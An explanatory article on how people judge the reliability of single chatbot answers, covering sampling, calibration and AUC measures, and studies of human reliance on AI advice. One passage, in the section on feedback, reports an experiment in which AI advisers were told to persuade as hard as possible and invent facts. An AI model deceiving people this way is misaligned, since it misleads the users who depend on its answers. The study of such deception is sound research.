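# Judging how far to trust an AI system when it shows only one answer

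## Why AI systems show one answer and what that hides

An AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini takes a question in ordinary language and returns one written reply. The reply comes from a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which. Most replies are fluent and most are right, but a wrong reply usually looks just like a right one, so the reader has to decide how far to believe it. Engineers and psychologists studied a similar decision long before chatbots, in people who worked with autopilots and ship navigation systems, and AI researchers have adopted their vocabulary of trust and reliance. Chatbots further complicate the decision because the reply on the screen is one of many that the same model could have produced.

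### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software then picks one token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, in a step called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

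A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The model first gives each candidate token i a raw score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are in the running, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a 73% chance. At 0.5 its chance rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As the temperature approaches zero, the software takes the top-scoring token practically every time, and the same question brings much the same reply. That makes the reply repeatable, but it does nothing to make it correct, because the top-scoring token may well belong to a false sentence.

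Small differences can grow, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. A reply to "Who invented the lightbulb?" that begins with "Thomas" will continue with Edison, while one that begins with "Several" will probably become a short history that includes other inventors. Often only the order of the points or the choice of examples varies, but sometimes the answer itself does.

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) includes ten replies that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave to one riddle. The riddle was which of three girls from different families has an elder brother. Keira is a firstborn with a brother, Clarissa is a last-born with a brother, and Olive is a last-born with a sister. The answer is Clarissa. Eight of the replies started by naming Keira and two by naming Clarissa. Of the eight, two went on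 to say that Clarissa had the elder brother, and one concluded that nobody did. All ten sounded equally sure. The paper's example of a one-answer screen shows a reply that names Keira and gives a short chain of reasons. A person looking at that screen would have had no hint that other replies gave a different answer.

The researchers had set the temperature to 1 so that ten replies would be enough to show some variation. They did not know what temperature ChatGPT itself used, and neither did its ordinary users. Today's leading models should have little trouble with this riddle, but they still sample their replies, and those replies can contradict each other when a model has learned a fact only weakly.

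### From a list of results to one reply

Programs that answer questions directly are older than the web. Prospect magazine traces them to Baseball, an MIT program from 1961 that read questions about baseball games from punch cards. Ask Jeeves brought the idea to the web in the 1990s. The search engines that came to dominate instead ranked documents and left users to open and compare them.

Google's leadership saw its list of links as a step towards giving a single answer. In 2009 Eric Schmidt, who then ran the company, told an interviewer that the long-term goal was "to be able to give you one answer" (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable, *Can Google Ever Provide "Exactly The Right Answer"?*, 2009). People soon objected that the right answer can change over time or differ from one person to the next, and that some questions have several. Two years later, Schmidt described a strategic move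 away from links and towards computing "the right answer" (Nieman Lab, 2011).

In January 2014 Google introduced featured snippets, boxes above the ordinary search results that show an extract from a single web page. Google says the format is especially useful on phones and in voice searches, where a page of ten links works less well. It also says it never meant the box to be a sole source of information, and it cited an outside test that found 97.4% of snippets and related formats accurate.

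Google's own list of failed featured snippets includes one that said Barack Obama was planning a coup and another that offered sundials as the way the Romans told the time at night. Searches for "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" returned contradictory answers, because the software favoured pages that agreed with the wording of the question. People who ran only one of those searches saw one answer and had no reason to suspect that the other existed.

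Voice assistants removed the list of results that search engines show beneath a direct answer. In a talk summarised by Anand, Cavedon and colleagues in *Conversational Search* (2020), Martin Potthast, a computer scientist at Leipzig University, said that a voice-only system usually gives no sign that any answer exists beyond the first. He called this the dilemma of the direct answer. Users get an answer quickly and conveniently, but it may be wrong, and they have fewer possibilities in mind when making a decision. In *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein accept that users seem to prefer direct answers but argue that the drawbacks are greater than they first appear, both for users and for the people who build search engines.

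Chatbots went further than snippets by composing the answer themselves. Shah and Bender (2022) criticised an influential proposal to rebuild search around language models, so that a search engine would reply like an expert in the field instead of pointing to documents. MIT Technology Review (2022), reporting on that criticism, treated such answers as part of the same trend as snippets. Bender did not object to all direct answers, and used a voice assistant in her kitchen to convert units. Unit conversion suits the format about as well as any task, since it has one right answer and a cook may well notice a large mistake.

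When Google put one page in an answer box, the competing pages were still lower down the screen, but a chatbot's competing replies do not exist until somebody asks again.

Designers have ordinary reasons to show one reply. It resembles a conversation, and it suits a phone screen or a loudspeaker. Ten replies would cost roughly ten times as much to generate and take far longer to read. Usage data may also make the format look better than it is. Zhou and Liu (2023), who studied direct answers in a technology company's internal search engine, point to what researchers call "good abandonment," in which a user leaves without clicking on anything because the answer on the page was enough. But a user who leaves satisfied with a wrong answer looks the same in the logs. A company that tracks clicks will therefore see the convenience of single answers much more easily than their errors.

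### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, gives the standard definitions of trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on. A reader relies on a chatbot's answer by acting on it or adopting it as their own.

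Trust makes people more likely to rely on a system, but it doesn't determine whether they do. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it. Conversely, a student who doubts a chatbot's answer may copy it anyway because the essay is due in ten minutes. So a survey of how much people trust a chatbot does not measure what they do with its answers.

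People can rely on automation too much or too little, and the review has an example of each. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators refused to use automated controllers and risked losing their benefits. Lee and See call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. People who write about AI now more often call them overreliance and underreliance. A person shown single answers can easily do both, overrelying by accepting a wrong answer and underrelying by rejecting a right one.

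What should a reader aim for, then? Lee and See's answer is trust that matches what the system can actually do. Part of this is the overall level, so that someone using a highly reliable system trusts it a lot and someone using a poor one trusts it little. But the right level on average is not enough. Take a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten, and a reader who gives every reply a 90% chance of being correct. The average is perfect, yet this reader will swallow the tenth reply as readily as the other nine. (Researchers measure the two abilities separately, as calibration and discrimination.)

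In Lee and See's terms, trust also has to be specific to the function and the moment. They had in mind the separate modes of an autopilot, where a pilot might reasonably trust one mode and not another. A chatbot has no labelled modes. It takes questions about the capital of France and about Belgian tax law in the same text box, and nothing on the screen shows where the model becomes less reliable.

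### How often leading models are wrong

AI systems have quickly become more reliable, but they still make factual errors. In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, had the best result on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declined to answer or was only partly right on the remaining 9% or so. It therefore gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

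The test questions are hard, so this result doesn't mean that one in eight everyday answers is false. When the firm updated the test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy. The original version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The top score at its publication was 4.8, barely better than that of a model that is wrong as often as it is right. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. At publication, models from three laboratories led in the six fields, so the best chatbot for a legal question was not necessarily the best for a medical one.

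Companies' own figures can be much lower. OpenAI's September launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate (how often a model makes false statements) of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that this figure had dropped to 2% within hours, and that the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol had dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the models' performance, and it kept adjusting the number.

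Hallucination rates like these are hard to compare because they are calculated in different ways. Artificial Analysis, for example, divides a model's wrong answers by all its responses that were not correct, including those where it declined to answer, so a model can score well by declining whenever it is stuck. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the three lowest rates on the current list. A low rate of this kind therefore does not show that a model is right most of the time.

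### What the reader has to estimate

Even if the reader knew the system's average accuracy exactly, it would only be a starting point. They need to estimate how likely this particular answer is to be correct from what is on the screen, which includes very little relevant evidence.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses this question as an example of obscure knowledge: on which US television station did the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* first appear? One model might name the same station every time it is asked, while another might name that station half the time and various others the rest. Either way, the user sees one unhedged sentence naming a station. The first model's reply usually deserves more belief, but the wording is much the same. Yona and colleagues find that current models are poor at conveying in words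 how uncertain they are.

If a model withheld its answer whenever it was unsure, it would also withhold many correct answers, because its internal signals of doubt do not separate right answers from wrong ones cleanly enough. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong on 25% of questions and whose confidence scores are, on average, accurate. To reduce its errors to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Companies are often unwilling to make their products that much less useful, so the models answer even when unsure, and some of those answers are wrong.

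Yona and colleagues would rather have the model answer and express its uncertainty accurately. "I am confident" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. This seems more achievable than eliminating error, since the wording has to match only the model's own state, not the facts. It would help with the second television answer, but not with mistakes the model makes consistently. A model that learned a false date in training can give that date every time, and "I am confident" would still match its state.

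## How to measure whether people judge AI answers well

A person who judges AI answers well believes the right ones and doubts the wrong ones. To measure this, researchers can ask people how likely each answer is to be correct, then compare their estimates with whether the answers were correct. They can also observe how people use AI advice that is sometimes wrong. Many studies ask people how much they trust the system, which is easier but doesn't show whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

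### Calibration error and AUC

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions and gets six right. Ana, Ben and Cara read all ten answers and write down how likely they think each one is to be correct. Ana writes 90% for every answer and Ben writes 60%. Cara writes 90% for each right answer and 30% for each wrong one.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far stated confidence is from the share of answers that are correct. Researchers first sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. For each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, ignoring its direction. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins that hold more answers:

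ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |conf_m − acc_m|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_m is the number in bin m, conf_m is the average confidence in that bin, and acc_m is the share of its answers that were correct.

All of Ana's estimates fall into one bin, with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.60, so her calibration error is 0.30. Ben's is 0. Cara's estimates fall into two bins. Her estimates of 0.90 were 0.10 too low, since all six of those answers were right, and her estimates of 0.30 were 0.30 too high, since all four of those were wrong. Her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.18.

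By this measure Ben does better than Cara, although his numbers are useless for deciding which answers to believe. The area under the curve (AUC) measures that ability, discrimination. Researchers take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the right one received the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = (W + T/2) / (N_right × N_wrong)

W is the number of pairs in which the right answer received more confidence, and T is the number of ties. The curve in the name plots the share of right answers a reader would accept against the share of wrong answers the reader would accept, as the reader lowers the confidence required. The area under this curve equals the fraction above.

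Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Ana and Ben tie on all of them and score 12/24, or 0.5, the average score for random guessing. Cara scores 24/24, or 1. She would still score 1 if she had written 20% for the right answers and 10% for the wrong ones, because AUC depends only on the order, so researchers report both measures. Psychologists who study people's confidence in their own judgements make the same distinction, which they call absolute and relative accuracy, as *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment* explains.

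Ana's problem is much easier to fix than Ben's. If somebody tells her that the chatbot gets 60% of such questions right, she can write 60% every time and her calibration error disappears. Ben would need information about each individual answer to do what Cara does.

### Following and overriding advice

In ordinary life, people usually decide whether to use a chatbot's answer without estimating the probability that it is right, so many researchers measure reliance directly. In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 of them used this design.

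The simplest measures are the agreement fraction, which is the share of final answers that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, another measure is the "weight of advice," which is how far a person moves from their initial estimate toward the AI's, as a share of the distance between the two. None of these measures accounts for whether the AI was right.

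Suppose Dan answers 20 true-or-false questions and at first disagrees with the AI on ten. On those ten, the AI is right six times and wrong four times. Dan switches to the AI's answer on five of the six and on three of the four. His agreement fraction is 18/20, or 90%, and his switch fraction is 8/10, or 80%. Splitting the ten disagreements by whether the AI was right shows where he went wrong. The names in the table follow *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025).

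| First answer | AI's answer | What Dan does | Name | Times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct AI reliance | 5 |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps his answer | Incorrect self-reliance | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps his answer | Correct self-reliance | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Overreliance | 3 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) gives formulas that turn these counts into two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often a person accepts right advice after first disagreeing with it, which for Dan is 5/6, or 83%. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who was right at first resists wrong advice, which for Dan is 1/4, or 25%. Ideal judgement would give 100% on both. Dan gives up a right answer for wrong advice 75% of the time, almost as often as he gives up a wrong answer for right advice.

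These ratios deliberately leave out the questions on which Dan and the AI agreed from the start, because a person who already knew the answer deserves no credit for relying on the AI. But the ratios don't suit much everyday chatbot use, because people often ask about things they have no answer to. Researchers can then compare how often people accept right answers with how often they accept wrong ones. They can also estimate the effect of advice by comparing people who saw it with a separate group who didn't, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. If 40% of the group without advice choose the AI's answer and 70% of the people who see the advice choose it, the increase is 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, an acceptance rate of 50%.

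Some studies measure appropriate reliance with a single combined score, which can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice improved such a score. People followed right advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to raise a combined score.

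### Trust questionnaires

In a typical questionnaire, from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people rate six statements on a seven-point scale, including "I trust the AI" and "I can depend on the AI." All six are about the AI in general, so Ben and Cara, who have much the same opinion of the chatbot overall, could give identical ratings even though only Cara can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

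Trust ratings don't predict behaviour very well either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who gave higher trust ratings followed the AI's advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), which draws on student interviews and think-aloud recordings, describes low trust in AI systems alongside heavy reliance on them. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that a person's general tendency to trust does not predict reliance on AI.

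A good questionnaire is still useful. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of such measures, describes a three-question scale whose scores changed when researchers made a system more or less trustworthy. The scores also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But the review points out that a high or low score cannot by itself show good judgement.

### How well people judge, compared with the model itself

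*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) used calibration error and AUC to compare people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

The 301 participants in its two main experiments were native English speakers living in the US. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, older models from OpenAI and Google, answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, including high school physics and world history. GPT-4o answered trivia questions. (The methods section shows that this was actually GPT-4o mini, a smaller model.)

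The researchers measured a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to different tokens. For a multiple-choice question, they used the probability of the letter it chose, relative to the other three. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true." Participants saw only the text, not these probabilities.

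In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table compares these readers' estimates with the models' confidence. The last column comes from the second experiment, in which the wording of the explanations varied.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People, default explanations | People, wording matched to the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | error 0.10, AUC 0.75 | error 0.26, AUC 0.59 | error 0.15, AUC 0.69 |
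| PaLM 2 | error 0.15, AUC 0.75 | error 0.29, AUC 0.60 | error 0.23, AUC 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | error 0.14, AUC 0.78 | error 0.17, AUC 0.59 | error 0.11, AUC 0.69 |

With default explanations, people's AUC was 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models, only a little better than guessing. A reader would score about the same on the ten answers described earlier by giving 90% confidence to four of the six right answers and two of the four wrong ones, and 50% to the rest. The models' own confidence had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, within the 0.70 to 0.85 range that Yona and colleagues report for such signals on factual questions. Very little of the useful information in the models' confidence about which answers were likely to be wrong therefore reached readers.

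On the multiple-choice questions, people were also badly calibrated, mostly because they believed the models too much. On trivia, their calibration was nearly as good as the model's, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Judged by calibration error alone, they would have looked fairly competent on trivia. That error may also be slightly understated, because the researchers pooled everyone's estimates before calculating it, which lets one person's overconfidence cancel another's underconfidence.

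The second experiment, with 179 other people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each explanation began by stating that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of its answer, then gave a long justification, a short one or none. The long versions typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The researchers spread these nine versions evenly over the questions, so "I am sure" appeared with unreliable answers as often as with reliable ones.

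People's confidence rose clearly as the wording went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure." They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. Yet the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference. Readers seem to have mistaken length for a sign of quality.

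The "not sure" explanations sometimes differed in content as well as tone, because the prompt told the model to explain why it was unsure. One question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The correct answer is A, their velocity. In one version, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure the answer was A, gave a muddled reason, and concluded that the correct answer was D. Participants who lost confidence after reading that were responding to the contradiction as well as to the words "not sure".

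#### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The researchers then asked what would happen if a model wrote "I am not sure" only when its own confidence was low. They reanalyzed the results of the second experiment rather than building such a system, keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" when it was higher.

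As the table shows, people's AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69, and their calibration improved for all three models. Results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less sure.

The figures are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, still better than with default explanations. A bigger uncertainty is how people would respond to a system that always worded its answers this way. They might learn to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it.

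Participants judged the model's answers better with matched wording, but their own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked an answer after seeing the model's, and 82% of the time they picked the same one. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could better recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. Outside an experiment, a person who doubts an answer can look it up or ask somebody, so the improvement in judgement may be more useful than this result suggests.

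### Later studies

All three models are now old, and the 2026 studies closest to this one do not repeat its whole design. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used answers from DeepSeek R1, a model released in January 2025 that works through a problem at length before answering. High school graduates judged whether its answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The 25 people who saw only the question and the answer were right in 53.8% of their judgements. They accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones.

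Those acceptance rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.53, so the newer model's mistakes were no easier to spot. The figure is not strictly comparable with 0.59, because a yes-or-no judgement carries less information than a percentage, and 25 people judging eight answers each is a small sample.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance and healthcare to judge 15 answers to questions from a critical thinking test. ChatGPT wrote the answers with GPT-5 in August 2025. Depending on answer length, participants recognised 71% to 81% of right answers but caught only 25% to 54% of wrong ones. They did best on wrong answers of medium length, but there were only seven wrong answers across three length groups, so the difference could easily be due to which questions were in each group.

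The wrong answers in this experiment should have been unusually easy to catch. The researchers planted each error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact, so the two contradicted each other, whereas a real mistake often comes with reasoning that supports it. Some participants noticed the switch, but many others accepted the conclusion.

Seeing an AI's answer can also make people too sure of their own. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people's accuracy rose from 63% to 69% after they saw a model's answer, but their confidence rose from 67% to 78%, so their overconfidence grew from 4 to 9 percentage points.

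### How far laboratory results carry over

The AI in these experiments is wrong far more often than most chatbots are in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, which meant including many hard ones. The models got 55%, 50% and 63% of these questions right, whereas GPT-4o mini got 85% right on the larger sample from which the trivia questions came. Palod and colleagues deliberately set the AI's accuracy at 50%. They argue that if the AI were nearly perfect, people who believed everything would do well, and researchers could not tell whether anyone was evaluating the answers.

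That is a good reason, but the choice of questions limits what the calibration results can show. Ana's constant 90% would be perfectly calibrated for a chatbot that is right nine times out of ten, though her AUC would still be 0.5. So the finding that people overestimate AI may not hold for today's more accurate models. The finding that people struggle to pick out the wrong answers depends much less on the error rate, but it still depends somewhat on the questions. GPT-4o mini's own AUC was 0.85 on the larger trivia sample and 0.78 on the chosen questions, and people might also do somewhat better on a more ordinary mix.

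Most participants know little about the subject they are judging. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and in nearly half the task had nothing to do with the participants' expertise. Such studies probably underestimate how well people judge AI answers at work. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time when they reported knowing the solution immediately, and about 47% of the time when they did not.

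General familiarity with a subject may help much less than knowing the answer to the specific question, but people who already know the answer rarely need to ask. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who rated their knowledge of a topic above 50% with those who rated it below. They found no reliable difference in AUC for GPT-3.5 (0.60 against 0.58) and no effect for PaLM 2.

#### Stakes

Participants usually lose nothing by being wrong, so they may not try very hard. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this with questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They picked questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment with 812 people, some earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They could also decline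 to answer at no cost.

Payment had a modest effect. With money at stake, participants who had access to the AI consulted it on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and they got 17% of answers right instead of 10%. Paid participants without the AI got 33% right. Payment hardly changed the confidence of participants with the AI, which averaged 74% with money at stake and 76% without. Unpaid participants without the AI averaged 30% confidence.

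In a 2026 preprint, Shaw and Nave report a similar result for reasoning puzzles. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), people who consulted it scored 25 percentage points above the baseline when it was right and 15 points below when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* describes a later experiment that gave half of its 450 participants a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback. These participants did better, but the faulty answers still lowered their accuracy.

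The lack of stakes explains part of the poor judgement in experiments, but probably not most of it. Palod and colleagues also paid participants 25 cents for each correct judgement, and their accuracy was still close to chance. But these sums are tiny. Someone checking the dose of a medicine has a much stronger reason to be careful, and none of these experiments shows how much more careful they would be.

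#### Feedback and repeated use

Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had no chance to learn from their mistakes as they went along. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*. Their participants discussed a series of science and reasoning questions with an AI adviser that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently helpful adviser 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful adviser no more often than the unhelpful one (38% and 48% of the time, respectively).

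Even feedback did not always stop people from following bad advice. In the first of the four experiments, which used GPT-4.5, people with an unhelpful adviser received four wrong pieces of advice, each followed by the correct answer. On the last question, about which they had started out very unsure, 61% still adopted the adviser's answer. These advisers had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and to invent facts if necessary, so they were probably harder to resist than a chatbot that gives a wrong answer unintentionally.

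Jones and colleagues argue that a laboratory study is more realistic without prompt, clear feedback than with it. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear, and a failed job application could have many causes besides a bad cover letter. In this respect, a participant who rates 40 answers without learning which were correct is in much the same position as an ordinary user.

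## What people go by when they see a single answer

People who read a chatbot's answer without checking it usually go by how well it reads, how sure it sounds, whether it fits what they already know, how well the chatbot has done before, and how they think chatbots work. All of these cues help people judge one another, and they have some value with a chatbot too. But a language model can write a fluent, confident and plausible answer whether or not it has the facts, and its success on one question can be a poor guide to the next.

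### Fluency and tone

A person who writes clearly and in detail about tax law usually knows some tax law, but a language model writes fluently about nearly everything, so the quality of its prose is weak evidence that the content is right. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites earlier research in which people nonetheless found fluent, well-structured answers more trustworthy, whether or not they were true. Similarly, longer explanations made participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues more confident.

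Readers can learn more about how far to trust an answer from bad writing than from good writing. For example, if an answer defends one option but ends by recommending another, something in it must be wrong, and a reader can notice this without knowing the subject.

Confident wording can greatly increase how often people rely on an AI's answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I.*, had 50 people play a trivia game with two AI agents. For each question, the players saw only the opening words of the agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", and not the answer itself. They could rely on the agent, winning points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or choose to look the answer up later for no points. They relied on the agent 95% of the time after confident openings and 10% of the time after hesitant ones. After moderate openings such as "I think it's...", they relied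 on a mostly confident agent 52% of the time and a mostly hesitant one 57% of the time. The players had little other information, so people who can read the whole answer probably depend on tone less.

Yona and colleagues found that current models are poor at sounding sure only when they are likely to be right, so their tone is not good evidence of accuracy. People also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the answer. In another of the trivia experiments, adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" made people see the agent as more competent and rely on it 1.7% more on average.

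### Experience, intuition and expertise

Ryser and colleagues ran an online survey from December 2024 to January 2025 to learn how people judge chatbots in everyday life. They recruited 192 participants, nearly all living in Germany or Switzerland, through their university, LinkedIn and email. Five had never used a chatbot. The other 187 could answer up to 15 questions, 11 of them open-ended, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations. The researchers sorted the written replies into categories.

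About two thirds of participants (68%) said they had come across hallucinations. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small decrease and 31% a large one. These figures are hard to interpret because some participants were sceptical from the start and had little trust to lose. Others lost trust during the survey, when the researchers showed them an example of a hallucination. One of these participants had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it.

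The researchers describe trust as something people learn in a loop. A person has a goal, decides whether to trust the chatbot, acts on its answer and then evaluates the result, which affects the next decision. This is a reasonable account of what people do, but they learn the right level of trust this way only if they find out when an answer was wrong, because they count an error they don't notice as a success. In the survey, 14% did not know whether they had ever encountered a hallucination, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback followed a useless adviser as readily as a good one.

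Ryser and colleagues present intuition as their main addition to earlier theories of trust. By this they mean quickly sensing, without deliberate reasoning, that something is wrong with an answer. One participant reported following a gut instinct when an answer seemed strange. The evidence is thin, since only about six people, 5% of those who had noticed hallucinations, credited intuition or common sense. Far more (58%) had recognised hallucinations by the poor quality of the content. But people can only describe the errors they caught, which probably looked bad, so neither figure measures how many convincing errors they missed.

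An answer that seems odd is still worth checking. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time, and a reader finds 95% of its right answers plausible and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 65 will seem odd to this reader, and 20 of those (31%) will be wrong, about three times the chatbot's overall error rate. But the other 80 wrong answers will seem plausible, so finding an answer plausible only raises the chance that it is right from 90% to 91%.

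Expertise makes plausibility a better test, because an expert finds fewer wrong answers plausible. Some of the survey's participants took this into account. One was more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they knew too little to judge it, or when it seemed illogical. The first two criteria work on any subject, but the third works badly on unfamiliar ones, where a reader may not be able to tell what is illogical.

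Perceived risk also affected what people did. A quarter of the participants said they checked more carefully when a mistake would have serious consequences. That is sensible, but some described it as trusting the information less. One reported trusting it 100% when it was fine to be wrong, and 70% to 80% when it had to be correct. Higher stakes should change how sure a person needs to be before acting on an answer, but they don't make the same answer less likely to be right.

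Overall, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's output, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. The 38% figure is probably too high, because some people who claimed to check everything also described relying uncritically on ChatGPT's summaries.

### Beliefs about how the chatbot works

People's beliefs about where an answer comes from affect what kinds of mistakes they expect. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students at King's College London while they used Copilot, the Microsoft assistant in the Edge web browser, which then ran on GPT-4. All had used chatbots or voice assistants before, but not Copilot. They explained their thinking as they looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a visit to a nearby city. One participant saw no need to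 check, explaining that the information presumably came from valid Google sources.

Most of them thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. This was fairly accurate, because Copilot searches the web and writes its answer from what it finds. It shows messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it works. They agreed that Copilot picked popular information but disagreed about what "popular" meant. Some thought it meant the top search results or the pages with the most clicks, others thought it meant the claims that appeared in the most sources, and one student thought it meant the answers that earlier users had liked.

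The search-engine idea has some practical value, such as making the students alert to hidden advertising, but it can also lead people to assume that somebody has vetted the content. Several students felt that Copilot's results ought to come from authoritative sources, then realised that they did not know how an AI would recognise one. They found the links in its answers reassuring even when they did not open them.

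One student asked Copilot about the drawbacks of thyme and opened a link. The page was about Sage & Thyme, a training course on how to talk to people in distress. The student was confused but still judged Copilot's list of drawbacks correct, only because it seemed logical that thyme might cause excessive bleeding or bruising.

The students also commonly believed that Copilot would give the same answer if they asked the same question again, as long as its sources had not changed. A simple database would do this, but a language model samples its words, so its answers can vary. When Copilot did not return what they wanted, the students often blamed their own prompts. Sometimes they may have been right, but someone who blames every bad answer on the prompt will not learn much about how reliable the system is. The sample was small and young, with an average age of 25, so it is better evidence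 of what kinds of beliefs exist than of how common they are.

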